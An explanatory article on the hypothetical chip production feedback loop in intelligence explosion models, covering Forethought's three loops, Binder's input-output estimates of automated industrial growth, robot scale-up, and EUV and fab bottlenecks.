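# The chip production feedback loop in intelligence explosion models

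## What is the chip production feedback loop?

The chip production feedback loop is a hypothetical process in which AI and robots take over building and running chip factories (fabs), and the new chips then run more AI and more robots. A cycle might begin with robots mining raw materials and hauling them to a site. Other robots would build a fab and the machines inside it, then operate it. The finished chips would go into data centers, where they would train better AI systems and run more copies of existing ones. Those AI systems would design better robots and direct those already working, and the larger workforce would start on the next fabs.

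The name comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress in AI could become very fast once machines can design better machines. The classic version involves only software, with AI writing better AI. Davidson and colleagues also considered hardware. More chips provide more compute, the computing power available to train and run AI, which helps even if nobody improves the software. A developer can use it to train a more capable system or to run more copies of the same system in parallel, which for an automated laboratory is like hiring more researchers.

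### How a leading AI chip is made

Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. Most of these companies have no chip factories and send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

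TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern in and add new material. These steps repeat for each layer until the wafer holds many copies of the circuit. The finest layers need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, which can weigh 165 tons each. Once the layers are finished, workers cut the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. Some dies are faulty, and the share that work is called the yield. A fab with every machine in place can still produce few working chips if its yield is low.

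An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory chips. The memory is the most expensive component and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the final step, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one unit. A shortage of any one of logic dies, memory or packaging can hold up production. In late 2025, memory was probably the tightest constraint.

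### Three loops and their delays

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops in AI development. They describe each by the work AI would take over and the main delay before that work leads to better AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training algorithms, data and other methods | About three months, to train a new leading model |
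| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | The quality of each chip | Many months, to bring the technology into fabs and print a stock of new chips |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running fabs, from mining onward | The number of chips | Years, to build new fabs |

Chip technology means better chips, and chip production means more chips. Suppose AI at Nvidia designs a processor that does twice as much arithmetic, and TSMC makes it in the same fabs at the same rate. Those fabs then produce twice as much compute each month, entirely because of chip technology. If robots instead build a copy of every existing fab and keep making the old design, compute doubles through chip production. If AI researchers find a process improvement that lets an existing fab make more chips, Davidson and colleagues count it as chip technology, even though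 it increases the number of chips.

Their estimates of the delays are rough. They base the one for chip technology on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. If the stock of chips doubles at the same pace, making as many chips of a new design as already exist would take about a year. A developer could get enough for one large training run sooner by claiming a bigger share of the output.

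A delay of this kind determines a loop's generation time, which is how long one full turn takes, but not how much each turn adds. A loop that takes two years per turn and multiplies the stock of chips by ten would grow faster than one that takes a year and increases the stock by half. Davidson and colleagues point out that a sudden explosion requires both a short delay and a large gain per turn.

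The "years" given for chip production also cover a wide range. Putting the last parts of a fab together takes much less time than reproducing everything behind it, down to what the paper calls "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines". Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why a loop need not be as slow as its slowest part. First, companies will automate the quick parts first, and the resulting progress in AI will shorten the slow ones. Second, the slow parts often contribute little to progress. Their examples come from software, where collecting data from physical experiments matters less than training new models, and from chip technology, where basic materials science matters less than chip design. They offer no such example for chip production, and it is hard to think of one, since a leading fab cannot do without its lithography machines. For chip production,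 then, the argument depends almost entirely on AI shortening the long delays.

Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate the software loop first. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves and watch their own staff do it. The software loop's short delay also makes it the most rewarding to automate for anyone who wants fast progress. Chip research, as the paper defines it, is also virtual, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that AI companies do not control. Its tasks are also more varied, and checking a result often requires a physical experiment. They expect chip production to be automated last because it involves many kinds of mental and manual work throughout the supply chain, and because robotics has progressed more slowly than the rest of AI.

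The first step in this order matches what has happened so far. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the frontier AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. This is weak evidence about how long robots will take to follow.

### Where chip production enters an explosion

Each loop would probably still be running when the next begins, so Davidson and colleagues describe three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, better software alone is enough to drive very rapid progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs automated chip research, but people can still build and staff the fabs. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops and is the only kind that requires the chip production loop.

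They expect a full-stack explosion to be the least sudden because they are comparing a world where software alone sets off an explosion with one where software falls short and everyone has to wait for the fabs. Within either world, adding a third loop to the other two can only make progress faster. A weak software loop does not rule out an explosion. Later loops can even revive earlier ones, since a larger or different stock of chips makes it possible to use software that nobody could have used before.

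The paper sketches three ways this could play out:

- In the gradual scenario, AI progress is slow at first and becomes fast later, as the hardware loops gather strength.
- In the bumpy scenario, there is an early burst of limited size, and then a second and longer acceleration.
- In the rapid scenario, a software explosion raises effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) by at least six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, within months. The technology that comes out of it shortens the delays in the hardware loops, which are already moving quickly by the time software gains begin to flag.

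In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, AI far above human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion, so how fast fabs are built may well determine when it arrives. In the rapid scenario, such AI exists before the first robot-built fab opens, and chip production mostly determines how far the explosion goes after that. Davidson and colleagues think the gradual and bumpy scenarios have received too little strategic attention.

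The wider debate has a similar split. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the people who think most about the question into two camps. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven by algorithms at first and by chips and robots afterwards. The other expects chips and robots to drive most of the change from the start, with change speeding up over 5 to 20 years. The first camp draws mainly on mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and the second on economics.

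### What the loop assumes

The loop in its full form depends on at least four conditions.

- Robots can do the physical work. This includes mining, construction, transport, and the upkeep of delicate equipment inside a fab. 80,000 Hours observes that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that sufficiently autonomous robots will not be possible.
- Automation covers the whole supply chain. If one necessary step still needs people, the number of people who can do it limits the output of everything else. For chips the chain takes in the memory makers, ASML and the firms that supply ASML.
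- Energy and materials keep up. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centers together had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A chip without electricity sits in a warehouse.
- Governments let it happen. Regulation, war or limits on trade could stop construction even where the technology works.

Davidson and colleagues' basic reasoning is that twice as many robots can build twice as much. They say explicitly that this ignores limits on resources, but add that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer raw materials. Their estimates of whether growth would accelerate also leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

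The supply chain condition is probably the most demanding, because automating most of the chain achieves much less than automating all of it. If robots can do nine tenths of the jobs in chip making, the remaining jobs can still hold up every fab. People could fill those jobs for a while. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe an early phase in which AI directs human workers, before machines can copy themselves without help. This phase could raise output a good deal, but output could not keep doubling, because human workers can't be manufactured as robots can.

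### How the loop differs from today's growth in chips

Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, partly because manufacturers are making more chips and partly because each generation is more powerful. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that the chip production loop has started.

Money drives the growth today. AI companies rent out or use their chips, earn revenue and buy more chips with it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the frontier companies' compute grows by a factor of three to four each year and their revenue by a factor of four to five. Demand for chips is so strong that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. This is a feedback loop of a sort, but AI mainly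 contributes revenue, which pays the human engineers, construction crews and suppliers who build the fabs.

Some of the growth does not require new fabs. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity for logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while the rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. The number of logic wafers used for AI chips could therefore double about three times within existing capacity. Packaging and memory have no such reserve. Epoch AI found that the same designers consumed over 90% of both in 2025.

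The economic difference between the two processes is labour. In an ordinary economy, a company can reinvest its output in buildings and machines but not in a larger human population, and doubling a factory's size without adding staff does not double its output. 80,000 Hours argues that a general-purpose robot would remove this limit, because the economy could then build its own workers. Binder estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Without robots, 80,000 Hours expects the growth in chips to slow to a stop once one more chip would earn less than it costs. Rising chip sales are therefore weak evidence that the loop has begun, and a continuing fall in the human work needed to build each new fab would be much better evidence.

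### Who would control it

Davidson and colleagues argue that each kind of explosion would distribute power differently. A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the US, and could concentrate power in one country or even one company. An AI-technology explosion would give some influence to other countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, because it also depends on mining, construction and energy. They expect China and the Gulf states to be heavily involved in a full-stack explosion because they are able and willing to expand industry quickly under permissive rules. Authoritarian governments might also find it easier to keep savings high and invest them in further growth.

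China's position in late 2026 partly tests this claim. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, used it to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The site's entry in Epoch AI's data center directory, *Huawei Horinger*, projects growth to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

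The gap comes from a shortage of chips, not electricity, and US export controls are a large part of the reason. Cottier and Bye describe China's energy as abundant, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, identify power supply as China's edge. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

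These figures count against any simple version of the claim that a country with plenty of power stations and builders takes the lead once physical industry matters. The loop needs leading chips to start and the tools for making them to continue, and China is short of both. The Gulf states look even worse placed on this measure. TSMC's fabs are mostly in Taiwan, and its major investments abroad are in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

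But Horinger is only one site, and comparing flagship sites doesn't show the gap between countries. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of around two million. The claim also concerns a later stage, when robots could build the missing tools. A country that starts with a twenty-fifth of its rival's output needs between four and five extra doublings to catch up, which puts it far behind if doublings take years but much less so if they take months. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

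The other half of the claim, that power would spread widely, is also less secure than it looks. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could pull away from everyone else, and that the US and its allies already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes advanced chips alone, and the US might have to rediscover everything ASML knows. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept that cost if fast growth soon made up for it. But pulling away would be harder because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to those factories, and self-copying robots built in Germany would build the next generation in Germany. Davidson tentatively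 concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading, most likely by a US-led bloc extending existing export controls on AI chips.

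## How fast could automated industry copy itself?

Building more fabs requires more output from their whole supply chain, so the speed of the chip production loop depends on how fast machines in general can make more machines. Chip makers could outgrow the rest of industry for a while by outbidding it for steel, machinery and electricity. After several doublings they would already be buying most of the supply, and the loop could grow no faster than the industries that supply it.

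Economic theory suggests that these industries could grow far faster than they do today. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. Estimating the doubling time requires data about real factories.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made an early attempt to answer this question in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They sketch three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories where robots do all the physical work, and eventually builds things with atomic-scale machines (nanotechnology).

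"The Industrial Explosion" estimates that the first stage, in which AI directs human workers, would bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. AI could watch each worker through a phone's camera and give advice in real time, which might double the average worker's output. Better planning could bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best, which are about three times as productive as the mean. Output could double again if office workers move to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

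Tenfold is probably too high. Good instructions don't make a furnace melt steel ten times faster, and the gaps between workers partly overlap with the gaps between firms. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, later used US statistics on manufacturing plants and judged that AI could close only about a third of the gap between average and top plants. That would raise output per unit of input by less than 20%.

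For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the stock of robots would take to double if plentiful AI ran today's physical technology.

One way to estimate how fast automated industry could copy itself is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own value. Building complex factories can take longer than a year, and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, but automated plants could run at night. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

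The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to pay for themselves within a year, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Building factories quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, though cheap AI labour in robot making might lower it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

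Both calculations are crude. Dividing capital by yearly output gives a payback time, and if new machines start work at once, a payback time of two years means a doubling time of about 17 months. But the manufacturing figure ignores wear and counts food, clothes and medicines, which can't be used to build factories. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and builders on which manufacturing depends. Davidson and Hadshar's own estimates of the initial doubling time vary from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

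### The input-output model

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) replaces the single ratio with a model of the whole supply chain. The series is not fully independent of the earlier estimate, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output and capital.

The model is based on input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The row for steel, for example, shows how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars. Binder uses the 2017 tables, divided into 398 sectors, and adds government data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

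To find the fastest possible growth, suppose that nobody consumes anything and that all output goes back into production. Let x be the list of every sector's yearly output. For each dollar of output, the table A gives the goods a sector uses up, D gives the goods that replace worn-out capital, and B gives the buildings and equipment the sector needs. If every sector grows at the same rate g, then

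x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Output has to cover inputs, replacements and new capital. Only one mix of sectors can sustain this with positive output in every sector, and its growth rate is the maximum self-reproduction rate, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate. With a single good, the formula becomes g = (1 − a − d) / b. If each dollar of output uses 50 cents of inputs (a), wears out 10 cents of capital (d) and requires a capital stock of 50 cents (b), the economy can grow at 0.4 / 0.5, or 80% a year.

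Binder finds that if labour cost nothing, US industry could grow at 0.61 a year with plants running their current hours, or 0.85 a year if they ran around the clock, apart from realistic stops for maintenance and cooling.

Labour would not be quite free, because someone has to make the robots and the chips that replace people. Binder therefore adds two sectors:

- **Robots.** Each industry buys robot bodies in proportion to the physical work it needs. A body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it hardly ever stops. Its parts list is a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment.
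- **Compute.** Every industry also rents computing power from data centers, both for office work and to control its robots. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000 including its share of the building, power and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers. This assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, an estimate whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude.

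With these costs included, the maximum rate for plants running around the clock falls from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so output doubles in 0.69 / 0.79 years, or about 10.5 months. A coarser version of the model with free labour and current hours gives an average of 0.54 a year for advanced economies, the same as for the US. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

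### Why cheap robots don't make the economy double in weeks

A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, doing work worth $30 an hour, produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. An economy full of such robots still needs most of a year to double.

A hypothetical workshop has one $30,000 robot and $600,000 worth of machine tools, building and power supply. It produces $500,000 of new equipment a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and wear. The robot saves enough in wages to cover its price in six weeks. But a second workshop costs $630,000, and the first needs 15 months to produce that much. If each new piece of equipment goes to work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows at a rate of 500 / 630, or 0.79 a year, and doubles in 10.5 months. If the robot were free, the doubling time would fall by only about two weeks.

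The real tables show the same pattern. In the fastest-growing mix of sectors, construction makes up about 20% of output and machinery 17%, while robots make up 1.4% and data centers 0.5%. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that machine-tool makers would need about four weeks to make all the machine tools that go into replacing their own plants, and data centers would need about ten days to produce the computing that goes into replacing theirs. The whole economy in that version still takes seven months to double, because new plants also need inputs from other sectors.

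### What slows the model down

Binder tests the result by adding obstacles one after another. These figures are for plants running around the clock:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and compute at expected cost | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
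| Delays of 6 months for structures and 1 month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

If robots and compute both cost ten times as much as expected, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and doubling takes a year and a half. This is more reassuring about robots than about compute, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely. In a reply to readers of the series, Binder agrees that compute costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, but expects falling prices to end the slowdown before long.

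Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because steel that sits in a half-built factory for two years could have been used elsewhere to produce more than twice as much capital. With a two-year delay on all structures, the 0.79 falls to 0.49. Binder considers a delay of two or three months realistic if robot crews finish a factory in three to six months, because builders install much of the material near the end. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

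Metal shortages barely slow growth in the model. Iron is abundant, aluminium can replace much of the copper, and poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Energy limits growth more. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Powering the grid entirely with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would cut the growth rate to 0.45, even at the prices projected for 2030, and nuclear power would cut it to 0.50.

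This makes the table above look optimistic. Its third row is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but it lowers growth much less than Binder's models of an electric economy do. One reader also objected that reliable solar power needs far more than four hours of storage, and Binder agreed. Binder's later article gives a more plausible doubling time for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels, closer to two years than to one.

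### Starting from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output today and would have to reach 17%. Binder models this change with a simplified, 71-sector version of the tables. In the model, a planner decides how much each sector produces and where new capital goes, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its current level.

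Energy output is probably the best measure of progress, since everything else needs energy and power stations are slow to build. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years. Realistic delays raise this to about four years. The next doubling takes roughly another two years, because by then the economy has most of the machinery it needs. The number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million by the fourth year.

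Saving more does little to speed up the copying, because once investment exceeds about 70% of output, the limit is how fast the makers of machinery and metals can expand. Scrapping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, since much of the country's capital is housing. Factory operating hours matter more. If factories keep their current schedules, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with no construction delays.

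For the chip production loop, the transition probably matters more than the final growth rate. The first doubling from today's industry would take about as long as two or three doublings at the eventual pace. A forecast that assumes one-year doublings as soon as robots are good enough would therefore predict a given level of output several years earlier than the model it comes from.

### Faster ways of producing the same things

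So far the model uses the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy where labour is expensive. Binder's series also considers what would happen if companies chose methods suited to cheap robot labour, still without new inventions. The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from dropping things that only people need, such as most offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. In a version with short construction delays, a robot-run company's doing without these raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is most confident about this step. Companies could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years spends nearly all its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy.

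Older production methods can also speed up copying. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because industry has since replaced workers with machinery. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment, which is a poor choice at human wages, becomes a good one when robots are cheap. For the 97 sectors where a comparison made sense, Binder allowed the model to use methods from five different years, ranging from 1947 to 2017. Together with the other changes, this brought the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

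These gains are less certain than the basic result. The AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could become, and no measurements support its estimates. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new methods. The 2017 figures deserve more weight because they reflect how factories actually ran.

### How fast robot production could grow

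Denain and Rivière (2026) start from the current robot industry in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

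Production growth has sped up in the past when demand suddenly jumped. US tank production was already growing 2.6-fold a year early in the Second World War, and mobilization raised this to 4.5-fold. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. A similar jump in demand for robots would make output of the mature types double every 10 to 16 months.

Factories and parts set tighter limits. Building a robot factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Existing reducer makers could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if they sold only to humanoid makers. If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a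 year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck.

That is roughly in line with the 20 million robots in Binder's model after four years, even though Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers do everything. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. So the early robot numbers in Binder's model seem reasonable. But fast growth in one product is weak evidence that the whole economy could grow as fast. Tank production grew so quickly because car factories switched to making tanks, and an economy that tries to double all its heavy industry at once has no other factories to convert.

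### What the models take for granted

The input-output model assumes that production is fully automated from the first day. Binder, like 80,000 Hours, thinks that forecasts of slow growth rest on doubts about full automation, and allows that those doubts may be right. Binder adds that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well for specialist skills that take years to acquire, and chip making requires many such skills.

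High reinvestment is another assumption. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but Binder expects this to change because returns would be so high and rivals would be growing too. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the production of the second after two years. A reader of the series asked who would want all this output if humans stayed in control. Other readers suggested arms races and vast ideological projects, which could absorb the output but are not a forecast of ordinary economic life. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), judged that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

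The tables also measure goods in dollars and average over whole sectors. Even the version with 398 sectors takes its figures for capital per dollar of output from only about 70 broader industries, so a leading chip fab is treated as needing no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics plant. ASML's lithography machines are likewise grouped into a larger category of machinery. Binder doubts that chips would slow growth but accepts that the model could miss a bottleneck within a sector.

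## Would chip factories hold the loop back?

Leading chip fabs are among the slowest factories to build, and their most important machines come from a single company. If fabs can't expand as fast as the rest of automated industry, the chip production loop will grow only as fast as fabs do, even if steel and machinery production doubles more quickly. Binder's tables can't settle whether fabs would be this slow because they treat a fab as an average electronics plant, so evidence from chip making itself is more useful.

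### From a decision to working chips

A company that wants more chips has to order machines, put up a building, install the machines and then learn to run them well enough that most of the chips work. An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the US has given rough figures for each step:

| Step | Time it takes now | What more labour could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
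| Getting an EUV machine | 12 to 18 months from the order, with 4 to 5 months of assembly | The wait for specialized parts | Grinding the optics, testing and calibration |
| Building the fab | About 18 months in Taiwan, 38 in the US | Planning and construction | About a month for concrete to reach full strength |
| Installing an EUV machine | About 3 to 4 months | Setting up and connecting the machine | Test running, to reveal faults that appear with time |
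| Raising yield at the leading edge | 1 to 2 years | Analysis of defects | Trial runs with real wafers |
| Making one wafer | Months | Little | Thousands of steps, one after another |

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a similar figure in an early 2026 interview, saying that a fab takes two to three years to build. A data center takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months.

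A company can order its EUV machines before it breaks ground, so the wait for them can overlap with construction. But the machines can't be installed until the building is finished, and work on yield can't start until they're in place. The total is a little under three years in the best case (18 months of building, 3 of installation and 12 of yield work) and five and a half years in the worst. The fab sells some chips before its yield is good, so the new output arrives gradually.

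The engineer thinks AI could save three to six months of construction through better planning. That estimate is probably too low for a world with plenty of robot builders. A fab takes 20 months longer to build in the US than in Taiwan. Concrete takes as long to harden in both places, so most of the difference must come from how people organize and carry out the work.

Yield improvements are harder to speed up. A small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and existing models of the process don't capture all of these interactions. Some faults appear only when the fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and sensors can't detect others. AI could analyze a trial's results almost at once, but it would still have to wait for the fab to process the wafers. If a trial takes three months, a fab can run only four rounds in sequence each year, though it can test many changes in each round.

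But the one or two years apply to fabs introducing a new process. The chip production loop, as Davidson and colleagues define it, makes more chips of whatever kind already exists. A second fab with the same machines and process can start from the settings worked out at the first, so it should need much less time. The loop would need the full one or two years of yield work only when it also moved to better chips.

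### How fast output is growing in 2026

ASML reported selling 86 new lithography machines in the second quarter of 2026 (ASML, 2026), up from 67 a year earlier (ASML, 2025). Only a minority of these were EUV machines. Patel estimated that ASML could make about 70 EUV machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively.

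By October 2026, ASML had expanded its plans and intended to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If EUV output grows at the same rate, it will rise from 70 machines to 91 in 2027 and about 118 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. ASML does not need new clean rooms for this, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July results call with a summary in Chinese.

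The expansion ASML has announced still won't meet demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to expand further. Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that some customers already want to secure orders for 2030.

Chip makers' caution, as well as physical limits, holds down the current growth rate. Patel puts TSMC's investment at about $100 billion over three years, which is small compared with what its customers earn from the chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the economics of AI data centers, calculates that Nvidia would turn about $6 billion of TSMC's plant into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. One year of Nvidia's revenue also nearly matched the total that the five largest makers of chip equipment had spent on research and investment over 25 years.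 TSMC has been through many booms and slumps, and Patel says it prefers to give capacity to steadier products, such as ordinary processors, before the fastest-growing ones. A company convinced that demand would last could build a good deal faster with its current workers.

Memory makers are also expanding. ASML's memory business is growing by 75% because they are adding capacity for both high-bandwidth and ordinary memory, and because newer memory designs need more EUV layers. Patel still expected memory prices to double or triple again. Patel was less worried about advanced packaging, the main shortage a few years ago, because it is a much simpler process and its makers can expand sooner.

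The spare logic capacity that Epoch AI found in 2024 and 2025 seems to be shrinking. Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer, and Patel sees little room to shift more capacity away from phones and personal computers.

Sales figures overstate the growth in chip production. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* finds that the whole chip market is growing only 11% a year in constant dollars, and that higher prices account for most of the remaining growth in sales. AI computing capacity can still grow much faster, as Epoch AI found, because AI chips take a rising share of the industry's output and each generation can do more computation. But that share can't rise forever, and once AI chips fill most of the leading fabs, production of them can grow only as fast as the capacity of those fabs.

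### What a yearly doubling would take

Patel estimates that chip makers have between 250 and 300 EUV machines in use. To double that number in a year, ASML would have to deliver another 250 to 300, about four times the 70 it can make now. At its current output, the number in use grows by roughly a quarter in a year. With the two planned 30% increases in output, the number would double in about three years.

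To keep doubling every year, ASML would also have to double its own output every year. Suppose it managed this from 2026 onward, starting with 275 machines in use:

| Year | EUV machines made | In use at the end of the year | Growth in machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 25% |
| 2027 | 140 | 485 | 41% |
| 2028 | 280 | 765 | 58% |
| 2029 | 560 | 1,325 | 73% |

Even then, the first doubling takes more than two years, and growth is still below 100% in the fourth year. The count excludes improvements to the machines, which matter because newer models process more wafers per hour and ASML sells upgrades for old ones. It also excludes all the other equipment in a fab.

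However, each EUV machine can support a lot of data center capacity. Patel calculates that the Nvidia chips for one gigawatt need about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic, 6,000 of older logic and 170,000 of memory. Each advanced logic wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and all three types together need about 2 million passes. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so about three and a half machines can supply a gigawatt of new chips each year.

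Patel expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by the end of 2030. If all of them were used to make AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of new chips a year, several times the power capacity of all AI data centers in late 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of the machines. The supply of EUV machines would therefore allow AI chip output to double a few times even without automation. Patel still expects it to become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029, as shortages that are easier to fix end.

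Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data center capacity they supply costs about $50 billion. If the price of the machines rose fivefold, the data center would cost at most a tenth more. AI companies could easily pay for ASML's suppliers to build new plants, but those plants would take time to build and their workers would need rare skills.

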